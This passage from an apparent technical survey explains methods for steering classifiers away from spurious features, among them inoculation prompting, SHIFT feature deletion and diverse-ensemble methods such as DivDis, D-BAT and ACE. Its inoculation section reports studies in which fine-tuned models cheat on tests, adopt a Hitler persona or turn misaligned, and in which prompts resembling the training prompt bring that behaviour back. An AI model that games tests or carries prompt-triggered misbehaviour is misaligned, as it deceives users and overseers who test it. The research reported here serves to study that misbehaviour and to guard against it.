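Under complete correlation, the training data gives neither Group DRO nor JTT any information about which feature is intended. A model that reads the text and one that reads the expression both make no errors in the two groups that contain pictures, so Group DRO's objective does not favor either. In JTT, a first model that reads the text makes no mistakes, so the second model trains on the same data as the first. Stopping the first model's training earlier may produce some mistakes, but the labels of those pictures still agree with both features.

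Group DRO beat standard training on Waterbirds-CC, the version without conflict cases. But the groups in that version coincide with the labels, so reweighting them can only have changed the balance between landbirds and waterbirds, without giving the network any evidence about whether to use the bird or the background.

### Adding conflict cases

A developer who has no conflict cases may be able to write or collect some. The Redwood researchers tested this on the pairs of text features from their contests. They added passages from the two missing cells of each grid and labelled them by the weaker feature, as a developer would if that were the intended concept. For both probes and fine-tuning, the effect depended on the number of these counterexamples, not their share of the data.

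The compression account may explain this. Correcting a text reader that is wrong on 50 of 1,000 examples takes about 286 bits. Correcting the same 50 errors among 10,000 examples takes about 454 bits, because each error is harder to locate. Ten times as much ordinary data therefore adds less than 60% to the bits needed to correct the shortcut. With 500 errors in the 10,000 examples, the corrections would take about 2,860 bits. If this holds in practice, a developer with a large dataset may not need proportionally more counterexamples than one with a small dataset.

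In another experiment, the researchers added one whole missing cell to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested the classifier on the fourth. Suppose the two features are language and code, and code is the intended one. The training data are Spanish code (X), English prose (Y) and English code (X), and the test is Spanish prose. As with a single labelled conflict case for the smiling faces, the English code rules out a classifier that uses only the language, but not one that answers X if a passage is *either* Spanish or code.

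Adding the third cell moved nearly all of the 663 pairs towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats of log-odds (each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7), and the classifier labelled the fourth cell correctly in 69% of cases. The method failed systematically when the difference in strength between the two features exceeded about 12.7 nats, which is equivalent to odds of about 330,000 to 1.

Most of the failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. The competing feature also mattered, because the third cell hardly changed the outcome when that feature was leetspeak, which alters the whole text. One kind of conflict case may therefore be enough for many ordinary concepts, but a developer who wants a lie detector should collect both kinds.

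### Exaggerating the intended feature

The researchers also tried making the weaker feature more obvious without breaking the correlation. To exaggerate lying, for example, they made every sentence of a passage blatantly false. In one such passage, underground clockwork engines cause the tides. A classifier that had learned to detect emotional tone rather than lying still labelled the passage by its flat tone, giving that label a probability of about 99.6% (a margin of 5.6 nats).

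On average, exaggeration moved fine-tuned models 3.7 nats towards the weaker feature. This changed the winner in 58% of nearly tied contests, but not in contests with margins of 10 to 30 nats. Probes moved by only 0.22 nats, and the winner changed in only one of their 663 contests. Exaggeration is therefore useful mainly for fine-tuning on features of similar strength, and a developer has to know the intended feature well enough to exaggerate it.

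### Naming the intended feature

A prompt can also specify which feature a language model should use. The Redwood researchers preceded each passage with an instruction to use one of the two features and ignore everything else. For one feature, the instruction was to classify the passage by how many specific figures it contained. They compared the results with those from a prompt of the same form that named no feature.

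Each of the 663 pairs had two features to name, which made 1,326 tests. In the large majority of them, fine-tuned models moved towards the named feature, including in most of the tests where that feature had been losing. Models moved away from some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, when these were named, possibly because they had little room to gain. Naming also worked quite well for lying and the other safety-related features in a model with 27 billion parameters. But the move isn't always large enough to make the named feature win, so a developer would still need to test the result on conflict cases.

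The instruction hardly affected the probes, even though it came before the passage. It changed the model's answer but barely changed the model's internal representation of the passage, which is a probe's only input. A developer who can describe the intended concept but has no conflict cases therefore has a reason to choose fine-tuning over a probe.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer instead writes training prompts that ask the model to follow the *unwanted* feature or behaviour, then leaves that instruction out when using the model.

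In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the sentiment of restaurant reviews on a scale from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and the others scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. The researchers added an instruction during fine-tuning, for example that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews. The best such instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Instructions that named an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

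This problem is slightly easier than the smiling-faces one, because ambiance showed only whether a score was in the upper or lower part of the scale. The model needed the rest of the review to tell a 3 from a 4, so using the sentiment still helped it fit the training labels.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains the method as a form of "explaining away". Let π(y | x, C) be the probability that the model gives response y to input x in context C, before training. Let C₀ be the ordinary context and Cₛ the context with the added instruction. The instruction's contribution is

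A = log π(y | x, Cₛ) − log π(y | x, C₀).

Suppose training raises the probability of an unwanted response to 90%. That is a 90-fold increase from 1%, but only a 1.8-fold increase if the instruction has already raised the probability to 50%. The instruction already accounts for most of the behaviour, so training changes the model less.

This explanation predicts that an instruction works better if it makes an untrained model show the behaviour more often. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests, with the highest for the restaurant reviews. But the explanation doesn't fit one of their experiments, in which they trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that passed the visible test without solving the problem. None of their inoculation prompts made the untrained model cheat, yet the prompts still reduced cheating after training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026)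 also reports that such prompts often fail to produce the unwanted behaviour before training. So something other than explaining away must contribute.

### Does the model tie the behaviour to the prompt?

If every training example contains the same instruction, a model can learn to show a behavior only when that instruction is present. In 2026, researchers who repeated seven inoculation experiments argued that this accounts for part of the method's effect. In one experiment, they trained a model on answers that were both French and playful. They wanted to keep the French and used inoculation to suppress the playfulness. When the instruction was the same in every example, the model lost much of both traits once the instruction was removed. Irrelevant instructions also suppressed some of the traits.

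The researchers then used thousands of rewordings, so that the model couldn't rely on one fixed phrase. This restored most of the French and made the answers only slightly more playful. But in most of their other experiments, rewording brought back both the wanted and the unwanted trait. In one experiment, irrelevant instructions helped traits to generalise. The researchers could not determine how much of the usual effect comes from the fixed prompt. Wichers and colleagues' instructions about shoe size failed, which suggests that the content of the prompt matters too, at least for restaurant reviews.

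Behaviour that training ties to a prompt can return when the prompt is used again. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona from the experiments on weird generalisation by training it with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked for the model's name, in the answer format used in the training data. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers. In nine of ten training runs with inoculation, it almost never did so when there was no system prompt. But when they restored the training prompt, the rate was close to 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. A second inoculation prompt was safer, since only close copies of it brought the persona back.

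Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who developed inoculation prompting independently and gave their paper the same main title, observed a similar leak. They trained a model on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model malicious and evil. After training, a prompt that only mentioned writing code could make the model misbehave on unrelated questions. A made-up word in the instruction doesn't prevent this either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special quarantine marker meant to confine the unwanted behaviour, but prompts that resembled the training prompts still triggered it without the marker.

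The leak can be smaller if the model writes its own training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for false answers. When they then asked unrelated questions with the same prompt, about 12% of answers were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training data, and about 22% if another model had. When GPT-4.1 had written the data, prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer triggered any misaligned answers. Training on self-written answers did not help Qwen3-32B.

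Inoculation requires the developer to know the unwanted feature in advance and be able to describe it. Testing the finished model only with ordinary prompts may miss a behaviour that an instruction similar to the one used in training would revive.

### Deleting features from a classifier

A developer who can't name the spurious feature in advance may still recognise it inside the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a method for this called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). It depends on *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break another model's activations down into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as

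x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is a fixed direction, and each f is a number that measures how active that direction is on the current input. The vector b is constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Training keeps ε small and penalises large values of f, so only a few directions are active at once. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can recognise, such as language associated with women. (These directions are also called features. Unlike the features of an input discussed so far, they are parts of the model's activations.)

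Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors, labelled 0, and female nurses, labelled 1, so gender and profession were completely correlated. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, then took the following steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance on the training data would change if each sparse feature were zero, and keep the features with large effects. This left 67.
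2. Look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the words it makes more likely, and decide whether it is relevant to profession. They judged 55 to be irrelevant.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the original data with those features still missing.

The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column in the table gives the percentage of answers that matched the person's gender. A classifier that ignored gender would score 50% there.

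| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features deleted, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features deleted, chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Half of the test biographies were conflict cases, so the first two columns show how often each classifier followed profession when it conflicted with gender. The original classifier followed profession in about 24% of these cases. Deleting the features raised this to about 84%, and retraining to about 91%. Last-layer retraining needed examples from every group, but SHIFT used no labelled conflict cases and still came close to the classifier trained on balanced data.

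The person supplied the missing information by knowing that the task was about profession and recognising that language associated with women was irrelevant to it. They did not need to suspect beforehand that the model was using gender. The judgement would be harder if the two concepts shared a feature, or if the intended concept was difficult to recognise from examples of text. Marks and colleagues also tried the method on individual neurons, but they could interpret almost none of those that mattered.

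Another limit is that the autoencoders left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so inspection would miss any spurious feature in that remainder. Each new model also needs its own autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train.

Later papers made the procedure less work. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the person with a language model and applied the method to the larger Gemma-2-2B. But the automated version used information about the spurious feature to choose its candidates, so it doesn't show that a language model could discover an unsuspected one. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used the biographies again, with a faster way of finding the relevant features, and matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's accuracy with fewer features. Both results support the method,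 but the second comes from the same task as the original, where a person can easily tell gender and profession apart.

### Removing a direction during training

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the spurious feature. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* (2025) removes unwanted directions from the activations while the model is training, so that it can't use them to fit the labels. If v is an unwanted direction of length 1, the operation that removes it from an activation vector h is

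h′ = h − (h · v)v.

The linear classifier from the earlier derivation shows why this could work even under complete correlation. Its weights were proportional to a + b, so it followed the larger feature. Suppose the larger feature is the spurious one, a, and the intended feature, b, is perpendicular to it. If the developer removes the direction of a during training, only b remains to separate the classes, so the weights become proportional to b. The classifier then follows b in a conflict case, even after the developer stops removing a, because its weights have no component along a.

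If a and b overlap, removing a also removes part of b, so the classifier has less of the intended feature to learn from. If they point in exactly the same direction, nothing of b remains. A deep network could also still use the spurious feature, for instance through a direction the developer missed.

The method requires the developer to find the unwanted direction and recognise what it represents. Wichers and colleagues consider inoculation prompting easier because it only requires changing prompts. Finding the direction is particularly difficult if the developer has only the completely correlated data. Training a probe on those data would give the direction a + b. Removing that direction would make the two classes of training inputs identical, so the model could learn neither feature.

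## How can a learner keep several candidate concepts instead of one?

Group DRO, inoculation prompts and SHIFT all steer a single model towards one concept. Another approach is to train several *candidate classifiers* that all fit the training labels but disagree on conflict cases. A person then picks the one that matches the intended concept. For the smiling faces, one candidate would ideally use the text and another the facial expression.

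### Why an ordinary ensemble fails

The simplest way to get several classifiers is to train the same network repeatedly from different random weights, but the copies usually learn much the same thing. In the linear classifier from the earlier derivation, weights that start at zero always end up as a multiple of a + b, so all copies would agree on every conflict case. Random starting weights add some variety, but nearly all the repeated runs on DSprites produced classifiers that relied mainly on colour.

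Lee and colleagues tested an ordinary ensemble of two networks on Waterbirds-CC, where bird and background are completely correlated. Its worst-group accuracy was 34.8%. Picking the better network using labelled target pictures raised this only to 36.0%, so neither network was a good bird classifier. Their method, DivDis, reached 82.4%.

Training several copies of a model can also fail because every copy learns the same mixture of features. In a task with three input numbers that each predicted the label, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained models used a roughly equal mix of all three, so no model in the ensemble followed a single feature.

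One remedy is to make the members of an ensemble rely on different features. Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, trained image classifiers on 100 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures per class and measured how strongly their correct answers were correlated. The correlation was 0.60 between two ordinary networks with different starting weights, but only 0.14 between a network given only the outlines of objects and one that could use only small patches. More varied ensembles were also more accurate. Two ordinary networks reached 54.0% accuracy together, while an ordinary network and one trained on outlines reached 58.2%.

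This works if the designer can guess which restriction will separate the features. Restricting a network to outlines may separate shape from texture, but it wouldn't separate a smile from a printed word, because both remain visible as outlines. The next three methods don't require such a guess. Instead, they train classifiers to disagree on unlabelled target data. Disagreement on the source data wouldn't help, because those pictures are all labelled and at least one of the classifiers would be wrong.

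### DivDis: statistically independent answers

DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate) uses one network with several *heads*. The heads share all the layers except the last, and each gives its own answer. Lee and colleagues train them to minimise

source error + λ₁ · mutual information + λ₂ · regulariser.

The source error is the usual classification loss, summed over the heads. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the other two terms, which use only the target data.

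*Mutual information* measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Let p(a, b) be the share of target pictures for which the first head answers a and the second answers b, and let p₁(a) and p₂(b) be the shares for each head separately. Then

I = Σ p(a, b) · log₂[ p(a, b) / (p₁(a) · p₂(b)) ],

where the sum covers all combinations of answers. The result is in bits. It is zero if the answers are statistically independent, and one bit if two heads with balanced answers always agree.

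Lee and colleagues chose mutual information over plain disagreement because one head could disagree with another on every target picture by reversing the other's answers, while still depending on the same feature. Reversing the answers does not lower the mutual information, since each reversed answer reveals the original and the two still share one bit.

A head could also avoid the penalty by giving the same answer to every target picture, because it would then share no information with any other head. The regulariser prevents this by penalising a head whose overall proportions of answers differ from a set target, usually the proportions in the source labels. Removing the regulariser lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC from 82.4% to 77.5%, but made almost no difference on two of the four CelebA-CC tasks.

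In a simple task with points on a plane, the two heads learned similar functions at first. The functions began to differ after about 100 training steps, and eventually each head used a different coordinate.

### Choosing a head with a few labels

The second stage of DivDis selects one of the heads. For each target picture, it adds up the differences between the heads' outputs. For example, if one head gives label 1 a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.10, they differ by 0.85. A person labels the pictures with the largest totals, and DivDis keeps the head that labels the most of them correctly.

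Labelling random pictures is less efficient because many of them are not conflict cases. At a mix rate of 10%, a person would have to label 29 random pictures for a 95% chance of including at least one conflict case. At 50%, five would be enough. On the images that pair digits with photographs, Lee and colleagues found that one disputed picture was enough to identify the better head, while random selection worked with 32 labels.

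Heat maps may also offer a way to choose a head without any target labels. If heat maps of a source picture show that one head uses the digit and another uses the photograph, a person who knows which half matters can select the right head. This works only if the features are in different places.

With complete correlation, DivDis with four target labels outperformed two other methods that had 128. One added the labelled pictures to standard training, and the other used them to retrain the last layer. Unlike those methods, DivDis also learned from a large set of unlabelled target pictures, so the result shows that unlabelled data can replace many labels, not that four labels are enough by themselves.

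On Camelyon17, a large medical dataset, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy at recognising tumours in tissue samples from a hospital absent from the labelled data. The best of five other methods that used unlabelled data reached 86.7%. The result is evidence that DivDis is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that each head learned a recognisable concept, because nobody had specified two competing features for this task.

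### D-BAT: a second model that disagrees with the first

*Agree to Disagree* introduced D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), which starts from a worst-case argument. Suppose a first model h₁ fits the source data. Its error on the target data is unknown, because the target pictures have no labels. But if the intended function h* also fits the source data, then

target error of h₁ ≤ the largest disagreement between h₁ and any function that fits the source data.

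D-BAT looks for a function that comes close to this largest disagreement. It trains h₁ in the standard way, then holds it fixed and trains a second model h₂ to minimise

source error of h₂ + α · agreement between h₁ and h₂ on the target data.

Here α is a constant that sets the weight of the agreement penalty. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for label 1, the penalty for one picture is

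−log[ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ].

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two models give different answers when each model's answer is sampled from its own predicted probabilities. If both models give label 1 a probability of 0.9, the probability that they differ is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71 nats. If the second model instead gives label 1 a probability of 0.1, the probability that they differ rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20 nats.

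*Agree to Disagree* illustrates the idea with a crowned crane. Suppose the first model recognises the crane by a feature such as spikes, which a porcupine in the target data also has. The second model is trained to label the crane correctly but disagree with the first about the porcupine, which encourages it to use the crane's beak or red throat pouch instead.

The models train one after the other because training them together was unstable, so the result depends on what the first model learns. If it learns an equal mixture of expression and text, it gives a smiling face marked SAD a probability of 0.5. The bracketed term is then 0.5 whatever the second model predicts, so the penalty does not push the second model to change its prediction on that picture. D-BAT therefore needs a first model with a clear preference for one feature. Daniels and colleagues give a similar explanation for its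 poor results on datasets whose two features are about equally simple.

### ACE: confident disagreement on a few pictures

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) trains its heads together, but encourages disagreement only on the target pictures where they already disagree most. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate. With two heads, there are two kinds of disagreement: the first head answers 0 and the second 1, or the reverse. ACE repeats these steps:

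1. For each target picture, multiply the first head's probability of 0 by the second head's probability of 1. This product is the picture's score for the group "0 and 1". Calculate the score for the group "1 and 0" in the same way.
2. In each group, select the k pictures with the highest scores, where k is the number of target pictures times the assumed minimum share of that group.
3. Treat the group's answers as correct labels for the selected pictures. In the group "0 and 1", the first head gets the label 0 and the second gets the label 1.
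4. Train both heads on these *pseudo-labels* and on the real source labels.

If there are 100 target pictures and the lower bound is 0.1, split equally between the two groups, ACE selects the top five pictures in each group and ignores the other 90.

Even a slight initial difference between the heads can start the process. Suppose that on a smiling face marked SAD, the first head gives label 1 a probability of 0.45 and the second gives it 0.55. The score for "0 and 1" is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. On a smiling face marked HAPPY, both heads might give label 1 a probability of 0.95, which makes the score 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. ACE therefore selects the face marked SAD and trains the first head towards the text and the second towards the expression.

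The researchers gradually raise the lower bound from zero during training, so the first pseudo-labels go only to the most disputed images. When one kind of conflict case is much more common than the other in a dataset, they rank both kinds in a single list instead of selecting equal numbers of each.

Selecting from each group separately can penalise heads that disagree without each following a single feature. Suppose one head outputs 1 only if the face smiles *and* the word is HAPPY, and another outputs 1 if *either* holds. They disagree on every conflict case because the first always outputs 0 and the second always outputs 1. The version with separate groups penalises this pair because the group "1 and 0" is empty, but the single list can fill up with pictures from one group and accept the pair.

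### Which loss accepts the right answer?

The methods differ most clearly in how they treat the true concepts. Suppose half the target pictures show a smile, half have the word HAPPY, and the mix rate is 0.1. Smiles and HAPPY occur together in 45% of pictures, unsmiling faces and SAD in another 45%, and each kind of conflict case makes up 5%. If one head reads the expression perfectly and the other reads the text perfectly, their mutual information is

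0.9 · log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 · log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits.

DivDis therefore penalises the correct answer. To avoid the penalty, the heads would have to disagree on half the pictures, including 40 of the 90 on which expression and text match. Those 40 look like source pictures, on which the heads are trained to predict the same label, so training has to compromise between fitting the source labels and avoiding the penalty. At a mix rate of 0.5, all four combinations of expression and text are equally common, so the mutual information is zero and the true concepts have no penalty.

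The table compares the penalties on the true concepts with 100 target pictures. The number after ACE is the assumed lower bound.

| True mix rate | DivDis: shared information | D-BAT: pictures penalised for agreement | ACE 0.1: wrong pseudo-labels | ACE 0.5: wrong pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 90 pictures | None | On 40 pictures |
| 50% | 0 bits | 50 pictures | None | None |
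| 100% | 1 bit | 0 pictures | None | None |

ACE 0.5 selects 25 pictures for each group. At a true mix rate of 10%, each group contains only five pictures where the concepts conflict, so the other 20 selections force the heads to disagree on pictures where the concepts agree.

Daniels and colleagues describe this difference using the term *proper scoring*. A loss is proper if no other answer has a lower loss than the true one. They prove three conditions for two concepts, considering only the loss on the target data:

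- DivDis is proper only if the concepts are statistically independent in the target data.
- D-BAT is proper only if the mix rate is 100%.
- ACE is proper only if the assumed share of each disagreement group is no higher than its true share.

The mix rate of two independent concepts depends on how often each has label 1. If one concept has label 1 in a share u of target pictures and the other in a share v, independent concepts disagree in a share u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v of them. This is 50% if either concept is balanced. In the CelebA-CC task with hair colour and gender, where blond men are very rare, the concepts are independent at a mix rate of about 75%.

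A proper loss can still accept wrong answers. Standard training with two heads is proper because both true concepts fit the source labels perfectly, but two identical text readers fit them just as well. ACE 0.1 has a weaker form of this problem. At a true mix rate of 50%, it requires the heads to disagree on only 10 of the 50 conflict cases and doesn't penalize agreement on the other 40. A low bound on disagreement is therefore safe but provides less information.

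The proof for ACE also assumes that ACE selects from the whole dataset, but in practice it selects from small batches. With a batch of 64 target pictures and a lower bound of 0.1, it selects three pictures for each group. If the true mix rate is also 0.1, about 37% of random batches contain fewer than three conflict cases for a given group, so ACE must give some wrong pseudo-labels even though the bound is correct for the whole dataset. Setting the bound below the expected mix rate would make this less common.

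### When pseudo-labels help and when they harm

Training a model on its own answers, or *self-training*, can reinforce its mistakes. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) studies when it instead removes a spurious feature. The paper considers a linear classifier whose score has an intended part and a spurious part. In the target data, the spurious part is random noise unrelated to the label. Training minimises the average of e^(−|score|), which favours confident answers whether or not they are correct.

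Suppose the intended part of the score is 3 and the noise adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The average loss is 0.077 with the noise and 0.050 without it, so training favors removing the spurious feature. If the intended part is 0, the same noise lowers the loss from 1 to 0.37, so training favors relying more on the spurious feature.

Chen and colleagues proved that self-training removes the spurious feature if the starting classifier is already fairly accurate on the target data and does not rely too heavily on that feature. The intended feature must also form well-separated clusters without abrupt edges. A network trained on completely correlated data may not be a suitable starting classifier, because it may rely almost entirely on the spurious feature. Ordinary self-training could then strengthen that reliance.

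ACE reduces this risk by giving its heads opposite pseudo-labels, so one head can keep the shortcut while the other moves away from it. Training on confident labels also pushes the boundary between classes into regions with few examples. Daniels and colleagues argue that the boundaries of human concepts tend to lie in such regions, so ACE should find separate concepts more often than mixtures of them. This is plausible for smiles and printed words, but less so for age, which varies continuously.

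Jain and colleagues used pseudo-labels differently, in a method called co-training, where a network given outlines and one that used small patches labelled pictures for each other. A standard network trained on the resulting labels reached 74.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.1% when both original networks were also standard. They also found that co-training could steer models away from a spurious correlation if the correlation was absent from the unlabelled data. However, the goal of co-training is a single better classifier, and the two networks' answers become more alike as it proceeds, so it is less suitable when a person still has to decide which concept is intended.

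### How ACE compares with DivDis and D-BAT

In the comparison described earlier, Daniels and colleagues used five mix rates and six datasets: a toy grid of points, digits paired with clothing, digits paired with photographs, and versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. Every method had two classifiers, and the score was their average accuracy on both concepts, compared with standard training.

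The results mostly matched the conditions under which each loss is proper. DivDis and D-BAT did best at the mix rates where their losses are proper, and ACE 0.5 fell behind only when the mix rate was below its assumed bound. ACE 0.1 became less accurate as the mix rate rose, which fits the weakness of a low bound. D-BAT's median accuracy was low at all mix rates, probably because several datasets had no clearly simpler feature for its first model to learn.

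Some results depended on implementation details. Raising the lower bound gradually helped ACE 0.5 substantially at low mix rates, where its final bound was too high. Selecting equal numbers from each group worked better on the three balanced datasets, and selecting from a single list worked better on the other three. A user therefore has to know roughly how the conflict cases are distributed as well as how common they are.

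Daniels and colleagues also used the original Waterbirds, where the correlation between bird and background is incomplete. A background classifier should label a waterbird on land as "land", but the source label is "waterbird", so training both heads on the bird labels penalises the background head for the right answer. The researchers therefore also tried giving the second head correct background labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent for both versions.

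| Method | Background: bird labels only | Background: both kinds of label | Bird, worst group: bird labels only | Bird, worst group: both kinds of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 68.7 | 91.8 | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 50.3 ± 5.4 |
| DivDis | 72.9 | 92.4 | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 66.9 ± 3.2 |
| ACE 0.1 | 74.0 | 89.7 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 54.3 ± 8.8 |
| ACE 0.5 | 90.7 | 94.8 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 75.6 ± 7.0 |

Background labels raised every method's background accuracy. ACE 0.5 gained only four points because it had already recovered the background well from bird labels alone. The background labels also raised D-BAT's average accuracy on birds from 60.2% to 89.6%. Its first model could now learn the background cleanly, so training the second model to disagree with the first pushed it more strongly toward using the bird. For the other methods, background labels made little clear difference to worst-group accuracy on birds.

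About half the target pictures in Waterbirds are conflict cases, which suits DivDis and ACE 0.5. The comparison therefore shows that both can tolerate some contradictory source labels, but it doesn't test them at an unfavourable mix rate. Two of the ACE researchers work at Aligned AI, which partly funded the study and has applied for a patent on the method, so a comparison by another group would be valuable. (The same study also applied ACE to detecting tampered measurements.)

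### An independent test of DivDis and D-BAT

Researchers at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne and IBM had already tested DivDis and D-BAT in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. Their first example uses points on a plane, where the horizontal coordinate is the intended feature and the vertical one is spurious. The first model uses the vertical coordinate, and they worked out which second model each method should learn. For DivDis, they used a version that trains its models one after the other.

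At a mix rate of 100%, D-BAT recovers the horizontal coordinate, while DivDis learns a diagonal boundary. This boundary fits the source data and disagrees with the first model on half the target points, so the two sets of predictions are independent. But the boundary uses both coordinates equally and matches neither concept. At a mix rate of 50%, DivDis recovers the horizontal coordinate and D-BAT does not.

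The same pattern appeared on digits paired with photographs, where accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix rate differed from each method's best one. This agrees with what Daniels and colleagues later found, and the researchers had no stake in either method.

The choice of network also mattered. With the same labelled data, one choice of unlabelled data let a simple fully connected network find the intended feature while a ResNet-18 scored no better than chance, and another choice reversed the result. Disagreement narrows the possible second classifiers, but several may still satisfy the loss equally well, and the network's inductive bias then determines which one is learned. Keeping several candidates therefore doesn't remove the problem of inductive bias, although it makes one easy feature less likely to dominate every classifier.

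These tests assumed that someone would always choose the best candidate, so the failures come from training, and more labels for choosing among the candidates would not have fixed them.

### Diversity without target data

All three methods need unlabelled target data that contain conflict cases. Yunis objected that a developer may not know where a model will operate, and tried to produce diversity from the training data alone.

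Yunis's first method trains networks in successive rounds. After each round, it finds the three strongest input directions in every weight matrix and prevents later networks from using them. Yunis tested this on images that each paired a digit with a photograph, swapping one half of each test image for the corresponding half from the other class. In the early rounds, swapping the digits caused errors on nearly every image, while swapping the photographs had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors on more than 60% of images, so the networks had begun to rely on them.

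The method made little difference in larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ten networks on ImageNet and measured how accurately a linear probe could classify CIFAR-100 photographs from their combined features. Blocking the earlier directions gave 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for an ordinary ensemble. A network may be able to avoid the blocked directions by learning the same features in a rearranged form.

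Yunis then penalised similarity between networks directly. The penalty compares which examples have similar activations in each network, so rearranging the same features doesn't reduce it. Probe accuracy rose to 35.7%, compared with 25.1% for a single network four times as wide. The penalty therefore helped the ensemble learn more useful features. But the probe combined all the networks, so the test can't show whether any one of them would give a person a clear candidate concept.

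In language modelling, the penalty made no difference. Yunis trained small models on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The loss was 7.69 with the penalty and 7.68 for an ordinary ensemble. Rewarding the models for producing different outputs on the training text also gave 7.69. Yunis notes that this reward encourages disagreement even when a prediction is correct, a problem that using unlabelled target data avoids.

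Without target data, a method may produce candidates that differ only in ways that never matter in use. A method of this kind can use target data to separate two features only if the data include cases where the features predict different labels.

### Guessing the mix rate and the number of concepts

Daniels and colleagues propose choosing ACE's lower bound by training it with a range of bounds and comparing the losses on held-out data. The loss should stay low until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rise because ACE has to select pictures on which the concepts agree. This comparison gave a very strong signal on artificial combinations of images and a moderate one on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, but it requires many training runs.

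The loss on held-out data can also guide the choice of other settings. For ACE, the combined loss on source and target data was almost perfectly correlated with test accuracy. For DivDis, Lee and colleagues had recommended source accuracy as a guide, based partly on the original Waterbirds, which has conflict cases in the source data. Daniels and colleagues later found no useful correlation between DivDis's source loss and its test error. When text and expression are completely correlated in the source data, source accuracy can't separate the text reader from the expression reader.

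Even with the right bound, the heads may disagree about something irrelevant. Suppose some target photographs are darker than any source photograph. Two heads could both use the text on ordinary pictures but make opposite predictions on dark ones. If there are enough dark pictures to fill both groups, ACE's loss on the target data can be zero. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a penalty that makes the network represent source and target pictures more similarly. This might remove the difference in brightness, but it could also suppress conflict cases, which are a real difference between the two datasets.

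The user also has to choose the number of heads. On the collages of four pictures, increasing DivDis from two heads to four raised its best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1% and on clothing from 62.5% to 66.1%. In the independent tests, using more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement, but the paired images contained only two main features. On the task with points on a plane, DivDis with 20 linear heads covered the whole range of boundaries that fit the source data, including the diagonal. A person choosing among those heads would see many mixtures as well as the two simple concepts.

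Extra concepts are a more specific problem for ACE because the number of disagreement groups grows quickly. Two concepts have two groups, three have six, and F concepts have 2^F − 2. With 100 target pictures and a lower bound of 0.1 divided equally among the groups, each group gets five pictures for two concepts, one for three, and less than one for four, which have 14 groups. A user could rank all the groups in one list or collect more target data, but would still have to decide in advance how many concepts to look for. Daniels and colleagues trained only two heads in all their comparisons, so their results don't show how well ACE works with more.

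## How does concept extrapolation propose to choose the right candidate?

DivDis and ACE can produce an expression reader and a text reader, but their training doesn't show which one the designer wanted. Concept extrapolation, the broader proposal behind ACE, is that when the features behind a concept stop predicting the same label, a system should work out several ways to extend the concept and then find out which one people mean. Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI explained the idea to host Daniel Filan in the 2022 podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*.

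### Splintering

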